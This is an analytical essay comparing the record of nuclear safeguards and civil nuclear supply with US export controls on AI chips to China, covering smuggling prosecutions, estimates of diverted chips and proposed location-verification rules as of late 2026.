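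These sums give the rate of diversion, but showing whether inspection lowered it requires the rate without inspection. India and Israel were the only two of these nine states that used supplied material for bombs, and also the only two whose supplies nobody effectively inspected. If inspection made no difference, the chance of this match would be 1 in 36. That would normally count as decent evidence, but it is weakened by the lack of a full list of uninspected exports. If such a list included five or six other would-be bomb builders that had kept their promises, most of the apparent effect would disappear.

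### Supply agreements and weapons programs

Because there have been few diversions, political scientists have studied weapons programs, which are more common. They ask whether states that received civil nuclear help were more likely to start or complete one. This question is broader than whether the supplied material was diverted.

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, analyzed more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civil nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. He concluded that countries receiving such help were more likely to start weapons programs and to acquire nuclear weapons, especially if they also faced security threats. He found that even help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying reactors, raised the risk.

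His dissertation sets out an earlier version of the analysis in detail. For each country and year, he counted the agreements that entitled the country to nuclear technology, materials or knowledge from another state. He then estimated how much each agreement raised the chance that a country without a weapons program would start one that year, controlling for its wealth, industry, rivals, military disputes, alliances, type of government and trade. He dropped countries from the data once they started a program, so agreements they signed while working on a bomb did not count.

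Each extra agreement went with an 11% higher yearly risk of starting a program and a 12% higher risk of acquiring a bomb. With the other set of program dates, the figures were 12% and 8%. Other factors had much larger effects. A long-standing rival raised the risk of starting a program by 868%, and crossing a threshold of industrial capacity raised it by 325%. But the combined effect of several agreements can still be large. Argentina had 15 agreements in 1968 and 23 in 1978, the year its program began by one dating. Fuhrmann puts the resulting increase in its risk at 88%, but effects multiply in this kind of model, so his estimate of 11% per agreement implies an increase of about 130%.

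These numbers are uncertain, partly because they rest on few cases. By the dating behind the 11% figure, only 13 countries in the data started programs after 1950, and the full model uses 12 explanatory factors to account for them, so one or two countries can change the results a lot. The same model puts the effect of industrial capacity on acquiring a bomb at more than 16,000%, mostly because there were so few acquisitions. The estimate for agreements also depends on which other factors are included. Without them, each agreement raised the risk of starting a program by less than 2%, perhaps because many of the largest recipients were rich allies of the United States, such as Belgium and Japan, that never tried to build a bomb.

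Causation could also run the other way. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to collect civil agreements, and Fuhrmann found elsewhere in his dissertation that suppliers were more likely to help states that were pursuing weapons. He tested for this with a pair of equations that estimate supply and weapons programs together, and still found an effect of agreements. The test depends on factors that affect nuclear supply but not the wish for a bomb. Fuhrmann used oil prices, energy needs and rivalry with a superpower, among others, but a superpower's rival may well want a bomb because of that rivalry.

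Fuhrmann concludes that his results cast doubt on the IAEA's effectiveness, because civil cooperation helps weapons programs despite the agency's safeguards. This goes further than his data allow. His count combines agreements with strict inspection, weak inspection and none, so it can't show whether inspection made a difference. A state could also receive a great deal of help, divert none of the supplied material, and build a bomb at a separate site. In Fuhrmann's figures this would look like a failure of safeguards, even though the inspectors had done everything governments asked of them.

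### Sensitive help, ordinary help and IAEA aid

Matthew Kroenig, another political scientist, thinks the danger lies in a much smaller set of transfers, which he calls sensitive assistance. These are help with designing or building weapons, the supply of large amounts of weapons-grade material, and help with building enrichment or reprocessing plants. He found that the twelve countries that received such assistance were more likely to get the bomb.

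When Fuhrmann put sensitive help and ordinary agreements into one model, both seemed to matter. The coefficient for sensitive help corresponds to nearly eight times the yearly risk of acquiring a bomb, or between five and six times with the alternative dates. Each ordinary agreement still raised that risk by 8 to 13%. Sensitive help had no consistent effect on whether a state started a weapons program. This makes sense, because a government that asks for a reprocessing plant has often already decided to start one.

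Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded to Fuhrmann in *Correspondence*, published in the same journal as his article, and he replied. If Kroenig is right, suppliers can go on selling reactors and training scientists as long as they refuse to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants, which has been roughly the policy of the Nuclear Suppliers Group since 1978. If Fuhrmann is right, that policy leaves a risk that no safeguards agreement covers. The statistics can't show with any confidence who is right, because only about a dozen countries received sensitive help and several of them also had many ordinary agreements.

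The IAEA inspects nuclear programs and also gives its members training, equipment and advice through its technical cooperation program. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, found that states receiving aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes enrichment and reprocessing, were more likely to pursue weapons. The finding is awkward for an agency that is supposed to do both jobs, but it has the same weakness as Fuhrmann's. A government planning a bomb would ask for this kind of aid, so the correlation may reflect which states applied rather than any effect of the aid.

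### Energy programs and what counts as one

Miller found almost no link between nuclear energy and the pursuit of weapons. His data cover every country from 1954, when the Soviet Union connected the first power reactor to a grid, to 2000. For each country and year, he recorded whether it had a power reactor and whether it began pursuing a bomb the following year. He left out research reactors, arguing that energy programs are bigger, more visible and more dependent on trade.

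His result depends on whether a reactor under construction counts as an energy program.

| Definition of an energy program | Yearly chance of starting a weapons program, with energy program | Without | Starts implied by the rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A power reactor in operation | 0.17% | 0.25% | 1 in 592 country-years, against 14 in 5,606 |
| A power reactor in operation or under construction | 0.51% | 0.20% | 4 in 780 country-years, against 11 in 5,418 |

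Under the narrow definition, countries with nuclear energy appear slightly less likely than others to start weapons programs. Under the broad definition, they appear two and a half times as likely, and the difference is close to statistically significant (p = 0.10). The last column, calculated from Miller's percentages, shows why the results differ so much. Three countries started weapons programs while their first power reactors were still under construction, so the result depends on whether they count as countries with nuclear energy.

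Miller prefers models that control for other differences between countries. In seven of the nine he ran, nuclear energy was associated with a lower risk of pursuing weapons, but none of the nine showed an effect distinguishable from zero at the usual 95% level. The broad definition gave a clear positive estimate only when he left out wealth and industry. Once he included them, countries with energy programs had about 40% higher odds of starting a weapons program in a given year, compared with a sevenfold effect for industrial capacity. The clear positive estimate also depended heavily on Iran, whose only power project had stopped when its weapons program began. Without Iran, the odds ratio fell from about 2.7 to about 2.1, and the estimate was no longer near significance.

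Miller acknowledges that real effects are hard to detect when events are rare. By a rough calculation, if an operating reactor doubled the yearly risk to 0.5%, we would expect about three starts in 592 country-years but would still have a one-in-five chance of seeing one or none. So Miller has good evidence against a very large effect but much weaker evidence against a moderate one.

The results are equally unstable when the measure is whether a weapons program produced a bomb. By Miller's main coding, 4 of 9 weapons programs with an energy program alongside them succeeded, against 3 of 8 without. If North Korea is counted as having an energy program, because an American-led consortium briefly started building power reactors there, the rates become 50% and about 29%, which looks like strong support for the view that energy programs help. But with another scholar's list of weapons programs,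 states without energy programs succeeded more often, at 60% against 50%.

Fuhrmann and Miller disagree less than their titles suggest. The agreements Fuhrmann studies cover training, research and plans for power stations, and more than twenty of the countries in his data that signed nuclear power agreements never started building a reactor. Miller studies the states that did build. Both could be right if small-scale help spreads skills without creating much dependence on the supplier, while a large energy program creates both skills and dependence. Miller offers roughly this explanation.

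### Knowledge that inspectors cannot safeguard

If ordinary nuclear help does raise the risk of weapons programs, it probably does so mainly by training people. Safeguards track uranium and plutonium, but inspectors cannot check how people use their skills. Engineers trained to run a safeguarded reactor can also build an uninspected one, so a sale can contribute to a bomb even if all the supplied material stays where the accounts say it is. This is the most serious objection to taking the record of inspected material as proof that nuclear supply is safe.

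Fuhrmann describes two ways this can happen. First, civil work teaches skills that a weapons program also needs, such as handling radioactive material, making fuel, working with unusual metals and controlling a reactor. The Soviet Union trained more than 300 North Korean nuclear scientists and completed a research reactor at Yongbyon in 1965, about two decades before North Korea started its own plutonium reactor there. The Soviet-built reactor has no recorded diversions. The training was still useful, though nobody can say how many years it saved.

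Second, nuclear skills can create the ambition to build a bomb. American training and supplies helped South Africa start a civil program in the 1960s, and South African officials later said that its weapons program grew out of a "technological can-do mentality". Fuhrmann thinks scientists and agencies that want to use what they have learned put pressure on governments that had no plan for a bomb. This is harder to show than the transfer of skills, because South Africa was also increasingly isolated and worried about Cuban troops in Angola, and its leaders had an obvious interest in describing the weapons program as the unplanned result of engineering work.

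Several facts limit the objection. Japan, Sweden, Canada and West Germany trained far more nuclear engineers than North Korea did and never built a bomb. Much of the basic science has been public since the 1950s, and ordinary universities teach it. Kemp's history of the centrifuge shows that many countries got basic machines working largely by themselves. Know-how seems to matter most for poorer states that already want a bomb and lack engineers. For them, a decade of foreign training could plausibly save several years. Fuhrmann's estimates are averages over all countries, so they are a poor guide to the size of the effect in the few countries where it matters.

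### Scrutiny and leverage

The main reply to the know-how objection is that civil nuclear supply also makes a secret weapons program easier to spot and riskier to pursue. Miller argues that foreign firms, regular imports and safeguarded reactors give intelligence services more to watch. A state that depends on foreign fuel and equipment for its electricity also has more to lose from sanctions.

To test the first half of this, he used 60 declassified American assessments of 15 countries' weapons programs, which other researchers had already compared with what those countries were really doing. American analysts underestimated the program in 14.8% of assessments when the country had a power reactor running or under construction, and in 51.5% when it did not. They overestimated it in 48.1% of assessments in the first group and 15.2% in the second, so they were about right roughly a third of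 the time in both. Nuclear energy made them suspicious, which is better than complacency for catching a bomb program but also leads officials to accuse some governments wrongly.

The government chose which assessments to declassify and may have held back embarrassing ones. If many of the missing documents underestimated countries with energy programs, the gap would shrink.

Between 1945 and 2000, countries pursuing a bomb were also under American nonproliferation sanctions more often when they had an energy program (29% of years) than when they did not (8.9%). Here too, countries with and without energy programs differed in other ways. For example, the United States had few civil supplies to withhold from a country like North Korea.

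Records of particular decisions show suppliers' leverage most clearly. At a 1977 meeting on how to respond to American demands, most of the Taiwanese officials present said that Taiwan had to accept them, because nuclear plants would soon produce half of its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced American and Canadian threats to its reactor supplies as it gave up its weapons program. Sweden had planned to make plutonium for bombs as a by-product of nuclear power, but its reactors used American heavy water. By 1963 its officials had concluded that reactors running on American enriched fuel made better financial sense, but these would come with American inspections, so the civil program had become an obstacle to making a bomb.

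All three were friends of the United States, as Miller points out, so they were easy cases. Leverage failed where the supplier had other priorities or the buyer expected no reward for stopping. Washington waived its sanctions on India and Pakistan for strategic reasons. South African leaders thought sanctions would continue because of apartheid whatever they did about the bomb. France faced no American sanctions at all.

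Miller warns in *Nuclear Energy and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a 2017 International Security policy brief on his article, that American leverage may be weakening. American firms were then building only a handful of the more than fifty power reactors under construction worldwide, and Russia had become the dominant exporter. The United States can still use trade, aid and security guarantees, but it would need other suppliers' cooperation to cut off a buyer's reactor fuel.

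The reply answers only part of the objection. An energy program may bring enough scrutiny and dependence on suppliers to cancel out the risk from the skills it spreads, which would explain why Miller finds so little overall effect. A research reactor, a few dozen scholarships or an IAEA training course brings much less scrutiny and dependence. Iraq, Libya and North Korea also received such help, and they had no nuclear electricity that a supplier could threaten to cut off.

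### How much credit safeguards deserve

Lack of interest in nuclear weapons is almost certainly the main reason for the low number of diversions. About 180 states are under comprehensive safeguards, and even generous lists of states that ever pursued a bomb include only about two dozen.

Inspection probably also kept some governments that wanted a bomb from using supplied material, though this is far from proven. The most persuasive evidence is how much they spent to avoid inspected reactors, as Pakistan did at Khushab. Without inspectors from the 1970s on, perhaps two to four more governments would have taken bomb material from supplied reactors, with Taiwan and Pakistan the most likely. This guess relies heavily on what India did with CIRUS and could easily be off by one or two governments in either direction.

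There are too few cases to tell how much of this effect came from the inspectors themselves. From the mid-1970s, inspection nearly always came together with American pressure, the threat of losing supplies and the refusal to sell reprocessing plants. These measures also reinforced each other. Safeguards would probably have had little effect on Taiwan without the American alliance, but Washington would have had less evidence to confront Taiwan with if there had been no inspectors.

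It is also unclear whether safeguards reduced the number of nuclear-armed states or only changed where they got their material. Pakistan built its bombs anyway, by a slower and more expensive route. Taiwan's program was delayed long enough for a defector and an American ultimatum to end it.

Iran could add another case. It is the first state known to have had enough highly enriched uranium for several bombs when inspections stopped, and it now has much less trade and foreign goodwill to lose than before. If inspectors later find the uranium untouched, fear of detection will look less important than many people have assumed, because no inspectors were there to detect a diversion. If Iran has diverted it, the bombing will be as plausible a reason as the absence of inspectors.

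## What has happened to exported AI chips

The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China only since October 2022, so the record on exported chips is short. Sellers shipped most of these chips with little assurance beyond the buyer's promise. The nuclear record suggests this is a weak arrangement, since India and Israel made bomb material in CIRUS and Dimona, reactors they had received on a promise of peaceful use.

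### Who needs a license in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules. A license is BIS's permission for a particular export. The rules grade chips mainly by "total processing performance" (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000.

Until November 2026, exporters needed licenses to ship advanced chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). They also needed licenses to ship to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the chips were going. Enforcement of the second requirement slipped for a year after the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing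 system from the last days of the Biden administration. This left an opening for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, which the department closed with guidance in 2026. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that nobody knows how many chips were shipped in the meantime, and that the guidance did not require data centers to stop using them.

The newest requirement took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the list, citing "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies based in the United States, or with an American parent, can still receive chips there without a license if the exporter reports on the shipments. The reports are monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export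 Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Commerce Department can add more countries, and it threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a worse export status.

| Buyer | License needed? | Terms or exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| In China or Macau, H200 or weaker chips | Yes | Case-by-case review if the exporter meets a list of conditions |
| In China or Macau, stronger chips | Yes | Presumption of denial |
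| Chinese-owned company in another country | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| In Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Yes, since 19 November 2026 | Exception for US-based companies, with reporting |
| In the United Arab Emirates | Yes | Exception for deals involving only preapproved entities |
| Data center anywhere that rents more than 12 million TPP to companies from embargoed countries | Yes, since 19 November 2026 | Case-by-case review |
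| In most allied countries, such as Germany or Japan | Generally no | The restrictions on Chinese-owned buyers and data centers still apply |

The entry for the Emirates comes from a law firm's summary, Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), which describes the license requirement as new. The government's summary of the rule names only the other five countries. Chip exports to the Emirates had already required licenses since 2023, so the change there is probably the exception.

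In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its blacklist, the Entity List, to companies at least half owned by firms on the list. BIS suspended the rule two months later, during a trade truce with China, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027.

### The terms for H200 sales to China

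The H200 is a version of the H100 with more memory. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell it to approved customers in China in return for 25% of the proceeds. The Bureau of Industry and Security set out the formal terms on 15 January 2026 in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). They cover chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

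To get a case-by-case review instead of a near-certain refusal, the exporter has to certify several things:

- American customers will not wait longer for their own orders because of the sale.
- Total shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of shipments to customers in the United States.
- An independent laboratory based in the United States will test a sample from the shipment, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application says.
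- The Chinese buyer will screen its customers and keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.
- The exporter will list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

Most of these conditions apply before the chips leave. The laboratory can show what the exporter shipped, but not what the buyer did with the chips. After delivery, the arrangement relies on the buyer's own screening. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate", but American officials can visit a site in China only if the Chinese commerce ministry cooperates.

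The cap is also high compared with the number of chips that smugglers are thought to move. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s in the United States, it could apply to sell up to 500,000 in China, several times one leading estimate of the number that smugglers brought in during 2024.

These terms have produced little evidence about compliance so far. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s, although it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026.

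### Checks after a sale

Most exported chips have gone to countries where the seller needed no license. The main check on those sales is an end-user statement, in which the buyer says who will use the chips, where, and for what. Sellers must also watch for warning signs, such as a new company placing a very large order. A seller that ships despite such signs can be liable if the chips are diverted.

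American officials sometimes visit the buyer to see whether the goods are there, which BIS calls an end-use check. In the early 2020s the bureau made more than a thousand of these checks a year, but they covered every kind of controlled export, from machine tools to chemicals. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, noted that the bureau had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. That region contains four of the five countries the government has now singled out over diversion.

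The bureau's whole budget was about $191 million in fiscal 2025, which had to cover both licensing and enforcement. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, notes that this is a fraction of the money involved in the smuggling cases. The IAEA spends a similar amount on verification alone, and governments send it accounts of their nuclear material. No government or agency keeps a register of the AI chips installed worldwide.

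Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large quantities of Nvidia hardware, shows how slowly these checks can work. The Commerce Department started investigating it in 2024 because of signs that chips were going elsewhere. The department asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. That month, American agents and Singapore police inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The Justice Department then took the lead, but it has announced no charges.

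The no-sell list may not have stopped chip shipments either. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the listing. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission. Megaspeed says it obeys export laws and will cooperate with investigators.

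Sellers also review their own conduct, but this is a weaker check because they profit from the sale. In a Taiwanese smuggling case, prosecutors indicted an Nvidia manager, and the company said it had "investigated this matter thoroughly" and found no sign that he knew of the scheme. It told Taiwanese officials that he should not be under investigation, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case*. Nvidia may be right about him, but a court will give its conclusion much less weight than an independent party's findings.

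The November rule puts more of this work on exporters. They must now obtain information about how a foreign data center checks its customers, including whether anyone in China owns or controls those customers. If the data center won't provide it, the law presumes that the exporter knew about a prohibited use.

### The smuggling cases

In November 2026 the Justice and Commerce Departments said they had charged 17 people in six investigations since Trump returned to office, for smuggling chips worth billions of dollars in total. Journalists have counted four or five main prosecutions. The table lists the best-known ones, two Asian cases and the Megaspeed investigation. Details of the Houston, California and Florida cases come from Justice Department announcements in 2025.

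| Case | What prosecutors or investigators say | Period | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro, United States | About $2.5 billion of servers sold to a Thai firm, many of which then went to China | 2024–2025 | Three people charged in March 2026, including a company co-founder |
| Lui, California | Over $300 million of Nvidia servers | 2023–2024 | Charged in 2026 |
| Hao Global, Houston | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, exported or nearly exported | 2024–2025 | The company and its owner pleaded guilty |
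| ALX Solutions, California | Chips worth tens of millions of dollars | 2022–2025 | Two people charged in August 2025 |
| Florida | 400 older A100 chips exported, later shipments stopped | 2024–2025 | Four people charged in November 2025 |
| Keelung, Taiwan | 74 servers smuggled and 56 more seized | Up to 2026 | Nine people indicted in August 2026 |
| Singapore | Servers worth about $390 million, obtained by misleading suppliers about the end user | 2023–2024 | Three people charged with fraud in early 2025 |
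| Megaspeed, Singapore | Suspected diversion to China | From 2024 or earlier | Criminal investigation, no charges |

Only the Houston case has clearly led to an admission of guilt. The status of the larger cases is easy to get wrong. *Chip-Smuggling Indictment Highlights Nvidia's Supply Chain and Export Challenges* (Hart, 2026) describes a Super Micro contractor as convicted, but its headline refers to an indictment and its details concern the charges against Greg Lui. The Justice Department's statement a month later mentioned only people it had charged.

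The Super Micro case is by far the largest. Super Micro builds servers around Nvidia's chips, and prosecutors did not charge the company itself. The $2.5 billion is the value of everything the Thai firm bought. Prosecutors give a firmer figure for only part of that in the indictment, where they allege that servers worth about $510 million went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. They seem to suspect that a good deal more was diverted.

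Prosecutors also say that the defendants used dummy servers to mislead auditors. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reviews the records of five prosecutions, which include an inspection involving 2,107 servers. Visitors to these warehouses apparently had no equivalent of the radiation measurements that nuclear inspectors use to tell real fuel from dummies.

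The Taiwanese case involves fewer chips, but Keelung prosecutors described a senior Nvidia manager as its central figure (China Economic Review, *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China*, 2026). The alleged scheme involved 130 servers with B300 chips, and the coast guard seized 56 of the servers in May 2026. Such a server normally holds eight chips, so the 74 servers that allegedly reached China would contain about 600. The charges are forgery and breach of trust, because Taiwan had not yet matched the American export rules.

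In nearly all of these cases, the chips went to a declared buyer and then on to someone else, as heavy water did in Alfred Hempel's business in the 1980s. Few resemble diversion in the nuclear sense, in which a government breaks its own promise by taking the material. In the Thai, Malaysian and Singaporean cases, the local government had usually promised nothing, so no government was answerable when the chips left.

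### How many chips have gone missing?

Court cases cover only the smugglers who were caught, so several groups have tried to estimate the total. Grunewald and Fist estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. They relied largely on public reports about smuggling networks. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has estimated the computing power smuggled to China by the end of 2025, counting stronger chips as the equivalent number of H100s. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, gives a range of 100,000 to 1 million H100s.

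In July 2025, Bloomberg reported plans for about 115,000 Nvidia chips that the builders of data centers in the deserts of western China could not legally buy. Its reporters found the plans in investment approvals, tender documents and company filings.

| Source | What it measures | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Chips smuggled in 2024 | 10,000 | 140,000 | Several hundred thousand |
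| Epoch AI | Smuggled computing power by the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1.6 million |
| MIRI | Smuggled chips, in H100s | 100,000 | Not given | 1 million |
| Bloomberg | Chips that builders in western China planned to install | Not given | 115,000 | Not given |

The figures disagree less than they seem to. CNAS covers a single year and counts each chip once, while Epoch AI covers several years and counts a newer chip as more than one. Bloomberg's number is for planned purchases, and a developer seeking a local government's approval has good reason to promise more chips than it can get. American officials told Bloomberg that they knew of about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips in China, which probably reflects what investigators could see in 2025 more than how many chips were there.

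Reported sales give a rough check on the CNAS range. In July 2025 the Financial Times found that dealers had sold at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia processors in China in about three months. At $50,000 a chip, including its share of the server and a black-market markup, that is at least 20,000 chips, or 80,000 a year, which falls in the lower half of the range.

The four largest American criminal cases in the table total about $3 billion, which would buy 60,000 to 75,000 chips at $40,000 to $50,000 each, assuming everything the Thai firm bought went to China. If only the half-billion dollars' worth that prosecutors specify went there, the total falls to roughly 20,000 to 25,000 chips. Investigators may have found a substantial share of the smuggling or only a small part of it, depending on which estimate is right.

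Import data alone do not show whether AI chips stayed in the importing country or went on to China. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips after the United States tightened its controls on China. Some of those chips probably went on to China, but many stayed in local data centers that rented them to Chinese companies, a practice that sellers widely believed was legal at the time.

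All these estimates are much less precise than nuclear accounts. The gap at Japan's Tokai plant was about 3%, while the CNAS estimate ranges from 10,000 chips to more than twenty times that number.

### Nvidia's reply

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that any AI chips had been diverted. In October 2026, the company told MIT Technology Review that the authorities and the press had found only an "insignificant" diversion of controlled American products, "a drop in the ocean" compared with the capacity China already has (Infobae, *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus*, 2026).

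In testimony prepared for Congress on 1 December 2026, Huang said Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China. The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help in chip smuggling* reports that prosecutors have subpoenaed Nvidia for information about Super Micro and Megaspeed but are treating it as a witness. The attorney general said he had no reason to call Nvidia anything but a good corporate citizen.

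Nvidia has a point that even $3 billion of alleged smuggling, spread over more than two years, would be small relative to its data-center sales, which came to about $115 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. For a government worried about China, though, the relevant measure is the number of chips, not their share of Nvidia's sales. Grunewald and Fist's middle estimate of the number of chips smuggled in 2024 alone is larger than the 100,000 H100s that xAI put into its first big training cluster that year. Smuggled chips are mostly scattered among many buyers, which makes them much less useful for training one large model, though still useful for running models.

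The company's statement also relies heavily on the word "found." How much smuggling authorities and reporters have discovered depends on how hard they looked, and for most of this time one American officer covered the whole region.

### The Chip Security Act and location checks

Congress may soon require better evidence of where exported chips go. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make exporters equip advanced chips with a way to show whether they have gone to a prohibited country. In early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, along with two other bills on exports to China. Eastland reports that the three bills changed very little in the negotiations. The defense bill still has to pass, but Congress has passed one every year for about half a century.

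The act lets the Commerce Department choose the method. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company statements, and location signals from the chips. These checks differ greatly in strength. If the department accepted company statements, the act would add another pledge to the one buyers already sign.

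The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement, which applies only "to the maximum extent practicable". Rehman (2026), a critic who claims no legal expertise, fairly objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice. A host with weeks to prepare can hide violations, whereas the Additional Protocol lets the IAEA give as little as a day's notice for most visits. The text also covers only chips exported or transferred after the requirement begins, so hundreds of thousands already abroad would be exempt unless they are transferred.

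The most promising method is the location signal. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with a built-in secret key to prove which chip answered. Light covers 300 km in a millisecond and nothing travels faster, so a chip whose reply arrives *t* milliseconds after the message was sent is at most 150 × *t* km away.

Singapore is roughly 1,900 km from Hainan, the nearest part of China where anyone might plausibly run a data center. A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 12 milliseconds must be less than 1,800 km away, even if the signal travels at the speed of light, so it cannot be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. A chip in Singapore would normally reply in a millisecond or two. A slow reply doesn't show where the chip is, because ordinary network delays can add any amount of time. Signals in glass fiber also travel at only about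 two-thirds of the speed of light, so a chip in Bangkok, about 1,400 km away, would take at least 14 milliseconds to reply and would need a closer server to meet the 12-millisecond limit.

The industry disagrees about whether this would work in practice. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but not in writing, that they could of course do it. Nvidia has not confirmed this. Infobae reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026 that the signal method would also be the cheapest.

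In December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centers, and confirmed to Reuters that it could show which country a chip was in. Customers choose whether to install it, and a smuggler would have no reason to. Nvidia has not said whether the software would help against smuggling. The company also needs to reassure customers, because Chinese regulators summoned it in July 2025 over fears that its chips contained tracking features or remote off-switches. Nvidia denied that they did.

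Even a perfect location check would leave a lot unanswered:

- It shows where a chip is, but not who is using it. A chip in Malaysia might be working for a company in Beijing over the internet.
- It does not reveal whether the chip is training a prohibited model or recommending films.
- A chip that doesn't answer may be broken, switched off, cut off from the internet, or in the wrong country, so silence is a reason to investigate but not proof of smuggling.
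- Nobody can use it to stop a smuggled chip from working. Foster plans to propose a stricter bill in 2027 under which advanced chips would have to verify a license before operating.

The silent chips would be equivalent to material unaccounted for at a nuclear plant. If one chip in fifty went silent every year for ordinary reasons, a country with 500,000 chips would have 10,000 to explain, and a smuggler could hide a fair number among them. Inspectors could account for some of them by visiting their sites, so the two methods would work much better together than either alone.

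### Chips on the four levels of check

Nuclear suppliers used four levels of check, from a bare promise up to the Additional Protocol. Nearly all exported AI chips get only the lowest level of check or the one just above it. The buyer signs a statement, the seller makes some inquiries, and there is a small chance that an American official will visit. The fair comparison for the smuggling record is therefore with nuclear supplies exported under a pledge. Its contrast with the nearly clean record of inspected reactors does not show that chips are harder to control.

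On that comparison, chips have done about as well as one would expect. The four largest American cloud companies bought about 1.3 million of Nvidia's H100-generation chips in 2024, by Huang's count. The CNAS middle estimate for smuggling is about a tenth of that number, and a smaller share of total sales. Most buyers apparently kept their word, as most recipients of uninspected nuclear goods may have done.

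A few failures did much more damage in the nuclear case, since a single reactor like CIRUS could supply a weapons program. One smuggled server makes little difference, and a government would need many thousands to build something comparable to a leading company's cluster. Smuggling that many gives investigators more chances to notice, but the loss of any single chip goes unnoticed.

Licensed sales with reporting conditions are closer to item-specific safeguards, because they attach checks to particular chips. The November rule's monthly reports on American companies in Southeast Asia and Brazil could become the first regular account of who holds which chips, though the exporters write the reports and nobody has said how often officials will verify them. Nothing yet resembles a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which for chips would mean a state accounting for all the chips it has. Malaysia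 may take a small step in that direction. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

### Do the Gulf deals test inspected supply?

Chip exports to the Gulf come closest to the inspected supply of nuclear material. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized exports to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, a Saudi state-backed one. Each could receive the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Microsoft had received licenses for its own data centers in the Emirates in 2024 and 2025, and G42 had agreed to cut its ties to Chinese suppliers.

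None of the smuggling cases in the table involves these chips. This is encouraging but very weak evidence, partly because there are so few buyers. By the calculation used earlier for states that sought nuclear weapons, a clean record for two buyers rules out only a failure rate above 78% at 95% confidence. The record is also short. G42 and Humain had held their authorizations for barely a year by December 2026, whereas some secret nuclear experiments stayed hidden for many years.

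G42 and Humain are also unusually easy cases, because both want many more American chips and a scandal would put future deliveries at risk. The same leverage kept Taiwan and South Korea compliant when they depended on American reactor fuel. If the two companies keep their chips in place, nobody will be able to tell whether they did so because of the security terms or because they hoped for more chips.

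Outsiders can't judge how strict the terms are either, because the department's announcement gave no details of who would inspect the sites, how often, or what would happen after a violation. The IAEA publishes its general conclusions about each group of states every year. A similar annual statement on the Gulf data centers, with the number of chips inspectors expected to find and the number they found, would be enough to start a record.

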